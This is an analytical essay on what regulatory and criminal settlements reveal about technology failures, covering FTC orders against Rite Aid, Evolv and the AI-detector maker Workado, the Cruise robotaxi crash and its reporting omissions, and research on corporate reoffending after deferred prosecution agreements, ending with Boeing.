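The general problem is still clear. Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Summarising the complaint, he wrote that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings and flagged too many harmless objects at higher settings. The FTC's examples of these objects included laptops, binders and water bottles.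 Other makers of scanners can test theirs with the same objects at each sensitivity setting, but they do not learn why the system confuses a laptop with a weapon.

The Workado case shows more precisely what failed. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor trained the model behind it. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. But Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing and other everyday text, and claimed that it also detected text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

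The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. On non-academic text, a mix of human and AI writing, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the text its customers typically submitted.

The FTC's press release conflates these two figures by giving 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the model classifies correctly, whereas 53.2% is the share of AI texts that it catches. If both results came from one test with 500 human texts and 500 AI texts, the model would have caught 266 of the AI texts. To reach 74.5% accuracy, it would also have had to classify 479 of the human texts correctly, wrongly flagging only 21.

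On the assumptions above, the model rarely mislabeled human writing as AI-generated and mostly failed by missing AI text. A developer who reads the press release may conclude instead that it was guessing at random. The complaint begins with the danger that a student is wrongly accused of cheating, but the figures the FTC chose are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

Even so, Workado's competitors can learn what failed, the likely cause and how often it happened in tests. A model that performs well on text like its training data may do much worse on other text, so a company has to test it on what customers will submit. Machine-learning engineers already knew this. The students had also posted their test results online before the FTC brought its case, so the agency's contribution was to connect those results to a product people were paying for.

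### What the orders make companies do

All three companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The orders deal mainly with what the companies may do or advertise next, so they contain little about whether anyone fixed the technology.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. The company also had to delete the system's photos and videos within 45 days, unless a law required it to keep them, and delete any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It had to tell third parties to do the same. The deletion protects the people in the photos, but it also means researchers can't use the images to measure how often the system was wrong, or to test whether better photos and visible confidence scores would have fixed it.

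The agreed order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) lets Evolv keep selling its scanners. The company may not make claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. It had to offer some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the chance to cancel, but not schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more.

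Evolv paid no fine. Ferguson explained that the FTC had sued under a provision that, since a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in 2021, allows only orders about present and future conduct. He thought even the right to cancel was at the edge of the agency's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought it went too far. In the deterrence formula, F was zero, so any deterrence had to come from cancelled contracts, lost sales and legal bills.

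A school deciding whether to cancel its contract with Evolv would want to know how many weapons the scanners miss. The order required Evolv to send schools a notice, but they can learn from it only that the FTC considered some of the company's marketing claims misleading. The notice doesn't cover knives, false alarms or sensitivity settings, although it links to the FTC's website.

Better figures had reached the public by accident. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two reports on a 2021 test of the scanners, which a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi ran at a stadium in Ohio. Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanners did relatively well, and withheld a 52-page one. In 2022 someone mistakenly sent the longer report to IPVM, a technology firm that had made a public records request.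 It showed that the scanners detected most guns, but missed two very small handguns, and detected only 58% of knives. The university later refused to give NBC a copy.

The FTC did pursue the published report. Ferguson wrote that, according to the complaint, Evolv had helped to design the test and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings, while advertising the result as fully independent. The allegation is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a vendor's "third-party validation". The order restricts what Evolv can claim about tests but does not require publication of a full report. Evolv told NBC Chicago that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products and had looked only at old marketing materials.

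Workado's order comes closest to producing the missing evidence. It paid no money, but if it makes a claim about how well a detector works, it must have reliable evidence and keep the supporting records. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lists them in unusual technical detail:

- the test data, where it came from and how the company processed it
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
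- the reasons for thinking that the test data resembles what customers will submit
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables that count each type of right and wrong answer

With these records, a competitor could see what the detector got wrong and judge whether a repair had fixed the problem. But Workado has to give them only to the FTC, within ten days of a written request. The order also doesn't require Workado to test its detectors if it stops making claims about how well they work.

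The FTC seems to have considered making part of this public. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a provision that would have required Workado to post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order proposed in April 2025 (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) doesn't contain this provision, and neither does the final version from August, but both refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Most likely, the FTC or the company had it removed from a draft, and nobody corrected the definitions or the notice.

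During the comment period, two advocacy groups asked for independent testing of the detector. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also wanted an evaluation from the model's developers and a finding that Workado's conduct was unfair as well as deceptive. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish the efficacy of its detection tools on its website. The FTC declined all of these requests, replying that the case was about an unsupported claim and that a ban on such claims, together with the duty to keep evidence, dealt with it adequately.

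That is a fair answer if the purpose is to stop Workado from misleading its customers. But a customer who relied on the old figure is no better informed. The email that Workado had to send to subscribers repeats the 98% claim and says the FTC found no proof for it, but gives neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2% figure. It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool as a guide to improve their writing.

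### The Character.AI settlements

The confidential settlements between Character.AI, Google and the families reveal less than any of these orders. Beyond what was already in the families' public complaints, they don't show why the chatbot behaved as alleged, how often it did so, or whether the companies promised any repairs.

Confidentiality may have been right for some of the families, who had reason to want privacy as well as compensation. But a company could pay a confidential sum and still publish a technical account of the fault with the family's details removed.

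In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the attorneys general objected that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. The FTC's orders against Rite Aid, Evolv and Workado each cover the company's successors, and those against Evolv and Workado require the company to tell the agency within 14 days if it files for bankruptcy. A similar public order against Character.AI might have given the states terms to enforce against a buyer, even if the public had learned nothing about the chatbot from it.

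### The order that the FTC took back

Public orders can also be short-lived. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of offering a feature that wrote customer reviews with specific details the user had never supplied. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews, and the order became final that December. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak had voted against bringing the case. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and in December 2025 the commission reopened the case and set the order aside.

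The FTC concluded that the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act, since the possibility that customers might misuse a tool does not make the tool unlawful. It also considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration had told the agency to review its earlier orders for such burdens.

In early 2025 a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that a tool for writing reviews was risky to sell, but a year later they would have had to revise that advice. No court had endorsed the commission's theory, so the commission could drop it without overturning a precedent. Companies that had removed similar features because of the case could bring them back. Others may have concluded that an unwelcome order is worth waiting out, which would make orders still in force less of a deterrent.

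The reversal matters less to an engineer, because a change of legal policy doesn't show whether Rytr's model invented details. The settlement didn't show that either, since Rytr admitted nothing and no judge examined the evidence. The Workado findings would hold up better if a future commission withdrew the order against the company, because anyone with a copy of the students' model can repeat their tests and check the figures.

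### The scores

In the table, an allegation counts as an answer if it is specific enough for another developer to check. The entries for Pieces, Evolv and Character.AI rely partly on published accounts of those cases. None of the seven settlements provides evidence that a repair worked.

| Settlement | Technical failure or false claim? | What failed? | Cause? | How often? | What changed? | Evidence that it worked? |
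|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (2024) | Disputed accuracy claim | No | No | No | Disclosures to customers | No |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Technical failure | Yes | Mostly: poor images, no testing, hidden scores | Counts but no rate | Five-year ban and deletion | No |
| Evolv (2024) | False claim, with some technical detail | Yes | Partly: the sensitivity trade-off | One unclear false-alarm figure | Advertising; some schools could cancel | No |
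| Workado (2025) | False claim about a model used outside its training | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the students' tests | Advertising and record-keeping | No |
| Cox Media Group (2026) | False claim | Yes: the product did not exist as advertised | Not applicable | Not applicable | Advertising | No |
| Character.AI and Google (2026) | Alleged technical failure | Only in the families' complaints | No | No | Undisclosed | No |
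| Rytr (2024, set aside 2025) | Alleged potential for misuse | Yes: invented details in reviews | No | No | A ban on review tools, since lifted | No |

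## The Cruise robotaxi crash and its settlements

Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company and subsidiary of General Motors (GM), settled with three government bodies over a single crash in October 2023. The crash also led to a safety recall, an outside investigation and an academic analysis, so readers can compare what they learn from the settlements and from other documents about the same failure.

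### The crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in downtown San Francisco, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at about 18 mph. The robotaxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her, too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

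About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, then stopped because its sensors registered one wheel turning out of step with the others. If they hadn't, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, as Koopman (2024), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The car's software never recognised during the manoeuvre that a person was there. The woman survived with serious injuries.

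### What Cruise left out

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and later published. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that Cruise's staff meant to disclose the dragging by playing officials a 45-second video and answering any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff didn't bring up the dragging. The staff were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

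The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles within a day and to describe what happened before, during and after each crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company sent the agency the full video on 3 October but omitted the dragging from the written report it filed later that day. It omitted the dragging again from its ten-day report and first included it on 3 November. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

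### Three settlements with the government

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, opened its case in December 2023 with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023). A Cruise employee had called the commission the day after the crash and described the first stop but not the dragging. By the commission's count, 15 days passed before it received a full account.

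In January 2024 Cruise (2024) offered to pay $75,000. A week later, in the *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why the company shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission accepted the modified settlement on 20 June, according to its *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024).

Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum penalty the commission could impose. But the commission's December ruling also cited a provision with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, under which each day can count as a separate offence. If that provision applied, 15 days could have cost Cruise $1.5 million.

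In its January offer, Cruise acknowledged only that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns" about whether it gave the commission accurate, complete and timely information. It promised to send the commission the same crash reports it sent NHTSA, along with monthly reports on cars that stopped, blocked traffic and needed staff to retrieve them.

Those monthly reports had little to do with the crash, in which the car moved when it should have stayed put. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to pull over so quickly. If he is right, a duty to report every stranded car would add to the pressure to design them that way.

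The city's transport agency opposed the deal in the *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024). It complained that the offer contained no account of the crash, no public access to the new data and no rules for handing over video, which it considered the best evidence in most crashes. It also wanted the commission to reach its own view of what had happened, rather than rely on reports Cruise had commissioned, so that the commission could prevent similar crashes by other companies.

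The NHTSA consent order followed on 26 September 2024, with a penalty of $1.5 million. It sets out as agreed facts how the crash unfolded and what Cruise left out of its reports. But it records only that NHTSA "asserted" that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed those reports, and it contains no admission that Cruise broke the law. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add detail about how its software had behaved. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and the order attaches the amended versions.

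Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan for better crash reporting. It also had to report every 90 days on:

- the miles its cars had driven, by postal code
- material changes to its driving software
- traffic violations by its cars
- the measures and thresholds it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough to expand or should cut back

These duties lasted two years, with an option for a third. The reports would have been far more useful to another developer than the order, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish them.

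In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year.

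The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence to that point did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. The settlement therefore corrected the company's own investigation on the question of intent.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. GM's private settlement with the injured woman was worth at least $8 million, and Cruise's other losses were larger. Claims Journal reported that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce. Most of this happened before Cruise had settled with any of the three government bodies. Any competitor frightened by the case probably had more reason to fear losing its permit and the public's trust than paying the fines.

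### Where the technical explanation came from

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of 2 November 2023 appears to be the first public document to explain the software's mistake. It came out a month after the crash and more than seven months before California accepted its settlement with Cruise. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, gives the fullest explanation in an annex to the Quinn Emanuel report.

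| Document | Date | Explanation of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Recall report | November 2023 | The software classified a frontal collision as a side collision |
| Exponent's annex | Published January 2024 | Why it did so, and how a map error contributed |
| Koopman's analysis | February 2024 | Earlier warning signs, and the decision to move without human approval |
| Settlement offer to California | January 2024 | None |
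| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | The sequence of events, but no software cause |
| Deferred prosecution agreement, in the Justice Department's summary | November 2024 | The car did not detect the woman underneath it |

Cruise's software kept the car in place after some collisions and pulled it out of traffic after many others, depending partly on where the impact occurred. In the recall report, Cruise explained that the software had classified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. The same thing could happen again if a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

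Cruise searched its driving records, ran simulations, and concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Quinn Emanuel put Cruise's total driving at a little over five million miles. At the estimated rate, the company should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance, and it had already had one. A single crash can't disprove the estimate, but it fits the 10 million figure better than the 100 million.

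Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars and updated the collision detection system. It said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October, but the recall report includes no test results, so another developer can't tell whether the update also works when the person is lying at a different angle. The report still gives at least outline answers to the first four questions of the test for usable safety knowledge, which none of the three settlements does.

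Exponent explained the cause more fully. To work out where an impact occurred, the software used tracking data from just before it. By then the car's lidar, which detects objects with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It treated the impact as a less serious collision, after which the car should stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

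Another developer can test for this by placing a dummy low in front of its own car, partly hidden from the lidar, and checking how the software classifies the impact. It can also check whether a map error could make a stationary car move again. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the Cruise car's side cameras the whole time, so a developer could look for better ways to use camera images after a collision.

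Exponent found no evidence that broken hardware or a software fault contributed to the crash. The components apparently worked as intended and still produced a dangerous result, so a developer that checks only for broken parts and coding errors could miss this kind of problem.

Cruise published the annex with sections blacked out to protect confidential business information, and Exponent did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. Koopman recommends assuming that both the annex and the law firm's report present Cruise as favourably as possible.

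His own analysis starts earlier in the sequence. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the impact, it lost track of her.

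The recall remedy covered only what the car did after hitting someone, so it did not address these earlier problems. Koopman argues that an automated car should treat an accident in the next lane as a danger to itself and others, and that after a collision it should not move until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone underneath. He says it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

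Koopman and Exponent also differ over whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing calculations in the body of the same annex, writes that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. A rough calculation supports him. At 18.4 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road, at 0.8 g, stops in about 14 feet. That leaves about a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to respond, which is too little for a human driver but possibly enough for a computer.

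### What Cruise admitted

Cruise admitted to the crime of filing a false report, but it did not admit that its software was unsafe. The Justice Department's summary had only one clause about the software, and it added nothing to what Cruise had published a year earlier.

Honest reporting is still part of safety, because nobody outside a company can learn from a failure it conceals. Cruise left out the part of the crash for which its software was most clearly responsible. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. A regulator with many crashes to review may not watch every video, so it has to be able to trust the written reports. Punishing a false report can therefore protect the supply of safety information, even when the settlement itself contains very little of it.

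Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation, which might encourage other companies to do the same. That credit probably wasn't why Cruise published them, though. The company had already announced that the findings would be public when it made its offer to California, and the judge then ordered it to attach the report to its request for approval. The negotiations with California may have done more than the criminal case to get the report published.

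The law firm's report is also the best source on why the crash reports were incomplete. A paralegal with little oversight drafted and filed them, although Koopman notes that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a draft that left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. Cruise says it adopted the firm's recommendations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Any company that has to report crashes could copy the approval rule without knowing anything about Cruise's software.

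### After Cruise closed

NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, which was a broader question than the recall addressed. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. Quinn Emanuel had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car, though its count and NHTSA's may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

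NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It did so because the recall was meant to fix the cars' behaviour after a collision, and because Cruise had gone out of business, leaving none of its software on public roads. The agency did not decide whether the cars had been careful enough before a collision.

The closure also means that nobody can tell whether the settlements changed Cruise's behaviour. At that point the deferred prosecution agreement was about two months old, and only the first round of regular reports to NHTSA had fallen due. Cruise had no cars on the road after the closure and so no new crashes to conceal, which means a clean record from then on doesn't show that it reformed.

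GM's history is a weak substitute for that test. In 2015 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement in which it admitted failing to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The defect was a faulty switch that GM had linked to 15 deaths. GM paid $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. It bought Cruise in 2016, and in 2023 Cruise withheld safety information from the same agency. Cruise largely ran its own affairs, so this is not a clear case of reoffending, but GM's experience evidently did not prevent a similar failure at its subsidiary.

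There is also little sign of what other robotaxi companies learned. The recall and the new reporting duties applied only to Cruise. Koopman addressed his recommendations to the whole industry but had no evidence that anyone had adopted them. Better evidence would be a competitor's recall of its own post-collision software, or a published rule that its cars wait for remote staff after hitting a person. Competitors may have made such changes without announcing them. If they did, they probably relied on the recall report and Exponent's annex, since both were available months before the first government settlement.

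## Whether companies that settle offend again

Cruise closed too soon to tell whether its settlements had changed it. Researchers have to follow many companies for years to learn whether settlements reform them. They study corporate recidivism, which is a company's repeated violation of the law after an earlier penalty or settlement. Much of the evidence on settlements comes from US criminal cases, where researchers can count the deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) and guilty pleas listed in a public registry.

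### Counting repeat offenders

*Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a widely cited report from the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing a DPA or NPA. Of these, 24 received at least one more such agreement, and 25 pleaded guilty to a later crime. The 38 companies account for 78 of the 535 agreements that the Justice Department had signed since 1992. Claypool concludes that these agreements do not prevent companies from offending again.

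A reoffending rate requires the number of companies that settled and could have reoffended, as well as the 38 that did. The 535 are agreements rather than companies, and some companies signed several. If the other 457 agreements all went to different companies, there were 495 companies and 7.7% of them were repeat offenders. With fewer companies, the share would be higher. The share would also rise with time, since a company that signed in early 2019 had only a few months to reoffend before Claypool's report came out.

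Claypool's count has no comparison group, so even an exact reoffending rate would be weak evidence about deterrence. Suppose 8% of companies with DPAs reoffend. DPAs would look effective if 15% of otherwise identical companies reoffended after pleading guilty, but harmful if only 3% did.

A new case can also concern old conduct. If a company signs a DPA in 2010 and faces charges in 2012 over bribes it paid in 2008, it has a second case but may have obeyed the law since signing the DPA.

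Claypool's evidence on broken promises is stronger. The agreements generally forbid further crimes, yet 12 of the 38 companies faced new enforcement before an earlier agreement expired, and nine more did within 18 months of its end. The department punished a breach only seven times in 535 agreements, with four extensions and three prosecutions. Some of the 21 cases may have involved conduct that predated the agreement. Still, a defence lawyer who knows this record can tell a client that prosecutors rarely revive a charge.

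The sentencing rules weaken the threat further. The federal guidelines count earlier deferred prosecution agreements as part of a person's criminal record but ignore them when the defendant is a company, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*.

The Justice Department estimates that about 10 to 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions involve a company that has already reached one with the department, according to JD Supra's *Here Comes DOJ*. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced a tougher line on corporate crime in 2021, in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*.

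The share of settlements that involve repeat offenders is easy to mistake for the share of companies that reoffend. Suppose 100 companies settle and ten of them later settle once more. Ten of the 110 settlements, or 9%, are then with a company that had settled before. If a single company settles ten more times instead, the share of settlements is still 9%, but only 1% of the companies have reoffended. The first pattern would suggest that settlements often fail, while the second would suggest that one company needs a different kind of penalty.

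To work around the lack of official statistics on corporate crime, *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) used three substitutes: financial institutions' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders, consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission. All three rose during the 2010s.

Reports can rise without any rise in crime. Whistleblowers may have heard about the large rewards, and consumers may have become used to a new complaints service. Lund and Sarin point out that mortgage complaints fell after July 2016 while every other category grew, which familiarity with the service can't explain on its own. That's a reasonable reply for the complaints, but the three sources mostly cover financial misconduct, and none separates companies that settled from those that didn't.

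Lund and Sarin also found a steep rise in the number of public companies prosecuted more than once between 2001 and 2018. Some rise was inevitable, because hardly any company can have an earlier case in the dataset's first year, and the number that do grows every year.

Their comparison of fines is more informative. Repeat offenders paid fines about twice as big as one-time offenders did, but they were much larger companies, and the fines were tiny relative to their assets or workforce. For example, a $100 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, while a $50 million fine is 1% for a company with $5 billion. If the gain from an offence grows with the business, the $100 million fine may fail to deter the larger company even though $50 million is enough to deter the smaller one.

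### DPAs compared with guilty pleas

Shirley's working paper *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (2023), hosted by Columbia Business School, has the comparison group that Claypool lacked. It covers 212 settlements by US public companies from 2001 to 2018, of which 127 were DPAs or NPAs and 85 were guilty pleas. The main tests use the years 2003 to 2018 and compare each company's record after its first settlement with its record before. Fixed differences between companies, such as a reckless founder who stays throughout, therefore do not affect the comparison.

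The table gives the estimated change in the chance of misconduct in a given year, in percentage points. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap between DPAs and pleas at least as large as the one estimated if the type of settlement made no difference. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05.

| Later misconduct | Original crimes included | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | p-value of the gap |
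|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prosecuted by the Justice Department | All | −14 | +2 | 0.04 |
| | Financial only | −18 | −21 | 0.89 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | All | −8 | 0 | 0.12 |
| | Financial only | −10 | +8 | Below 0.01 |
| Regulatory violation | All | +7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| | Financial only | +9 | +15 | 0.31 |

The first row is the main evidence that DPAs reduce crime more than pleas do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap disappears among companies that had committed financial crimes. The estimate for those companies, −21, is very uncertain because only 18 of their cases ended in a plea, but it does not suggest that pleas are less effective.

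Shirley's measure of crime may also exaggerate the benefit of DPAs. It counts a company as offending in every year of the conduct that prosecutors later charged. Suppose one company paid bribes in all eight years before its settlement, another dumped waste in only one of the eight, and both then obeyed the law. The briber's offending rate would fall from 100% to zero, and the polluter's from 12.5% to zero. In Shirley's sample, 38 of the 43 foreign-bribery cases ended in a DPA or NPA, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in a plea. If bribery schemes last longer than pollution offences, companies with DPAs will show the bigger drop even if the type of settlement made no difference.

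Crimes also take time to surface. Shirley downloaded the prosecution data in February 2019 and estimates that punishment typically comes two to four years after the misconduct ends. A company that settled in 2016 and broke the law in 2017 would probably not have shown up in the data as a repeat offender.

The paper's table doesn't support the claim in its abstract that companies with DPAs were more likely to commit further regulatory violations than companies that pleaded guilty. The difference could easily be due to chance, and among financial offenders, violations increased more at the companies that pleaded guilty. The safer reading is that violations rose after DPAs, and that it's unknown whether guilty pleas would have led to fewer.

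Shirley also tested whether particular terms affected repeat crime. Of the 127 agreements, 88 required a new or better compliance programme, 36 a monitor, and 19 someone to oversee compliance. None of these terms had a detectable extra effect, but the groups were so small that Shirley could have missed a moderate one. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) found that companies had fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left. If this pattern holds, whether a settlement appears to work could depend on how long a study follows the company.

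Companies that sign DPAs may fare worse than those that are prosecuted, although critics often call DPAs the soft option. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) compared 109 companies that had DPAs or NPAs with 496 that the government prosecuted. Three years later, shareholder returns were 21.4 percentage points lower in the first group. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower and employment growth 11.0 points lower. A company that shrinks has fewer employees who might break the law, so a fall in offences after a DPA wouldn't necessarily mean that the company had become more honest.

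### Size, selection and detection

In Shirley's data, companies with DPAs or NPAs had average assets of $74.6 billion, against $27.6 billion for those that pleaded guilty. A company 2.7 times as large has more employees and subsidiaries and operates in more countries, so more can go wrong.

Differences in company size alone can produce a large gap in repeat offending between companies that get deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and companies that plead guilty. Suppose the type of settlement has no effect, and every company consists of identical divisions, each with an independent 1% chance over five years of committing an offence that the authorities detect. A company with ten divisions then has a 9.6% chance of a new case (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a company with 27 divisions has a 23.8% chance (1 − 0.99²⁷). If the larger companies get DPAs and the smaller ones plead guilty, a researcher who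 ignores size will wrongly conclude that DPAs raise repeat offending by 14 percentage points.

Adjusting for company size helps, and comparing each company with its own past, as Shirley does, helps more, but neither accounts for how prosecutors choose who gets a DPA. They consider whether the company cooperated, reported itself and had already begun to reform. A company that meets those conditions might have behaved well after any settlement, which would make DPAs look better than they are. Prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one form of settlement over another, so researchers can't adjust for them. Shirley accepts that the study shows associations and can't establish what the settlements caused.

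Every study here also counts only detected violations, and a settlement can change the share that is detected. Suppose a company commits 20 violations a year and the authorities detect 10% of them. After a settlement, the company halves its violations to 10, but better reporting raises detection to 40%. The authorities now find four violations a year instead of two, so recorded violations double even though the company commits half as many.

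Shirley found that repeat prosecutions were more common after deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) with the Southern District of New York, an office with a reputation for aggressive prosecution. Its DPAs may deter less, but it seems at least as likely that its prosecutors keep investigating companies after they settle. The sample contains only 12 DPAs with that office.

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond settlements and reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time in Europe, Australia and the United States. Many companies offended occasionally, some chronically and others never. Edwin Sutherland found a similar pattern in the research that founded the field, which traced 70 large American corporations over an average of 45 years. Most had at least one violation, and some had enough for him to treat them as habitual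 offenders.

The average effect of settlements on reoffending is hard to interpret because a settlement can't improve the record of a company that would never have reoffended, and it may do nothing for a chronic offender. Any benefit would come from the companies in between, and averaging over all three groups would understate the effect on them.

Kluin and colleagues add that most studies look at only one or two types of offence, so they can't show whether companies repeat the same violation or commit different ones. The right remedy depends on which they do. A company that keeps breaking one rule may lack the expertise to comply with it, and training or outside testing might help. If it breaks many unrelated rules, the cause is more likely to be its culture or structure.

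### Boeing

Boeing is the most prominent recent example of a company that broke a settlement. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to a flight-control system. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in which Boeing admitted responsibility.

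Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. A lawyer for the families of people killed in earlier 737 MAX crashes argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement.

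Prosecutors relied on a narrower ground, telling the court in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The 2021 charge was about deceiving a regulator, whereas a panel coming off in flight is a safety failure, so the door plug doesn't show that Boeing committed the same offence again. But it shows that a company can still have a dangerous failure after three years under a criminal settlement about safety information.

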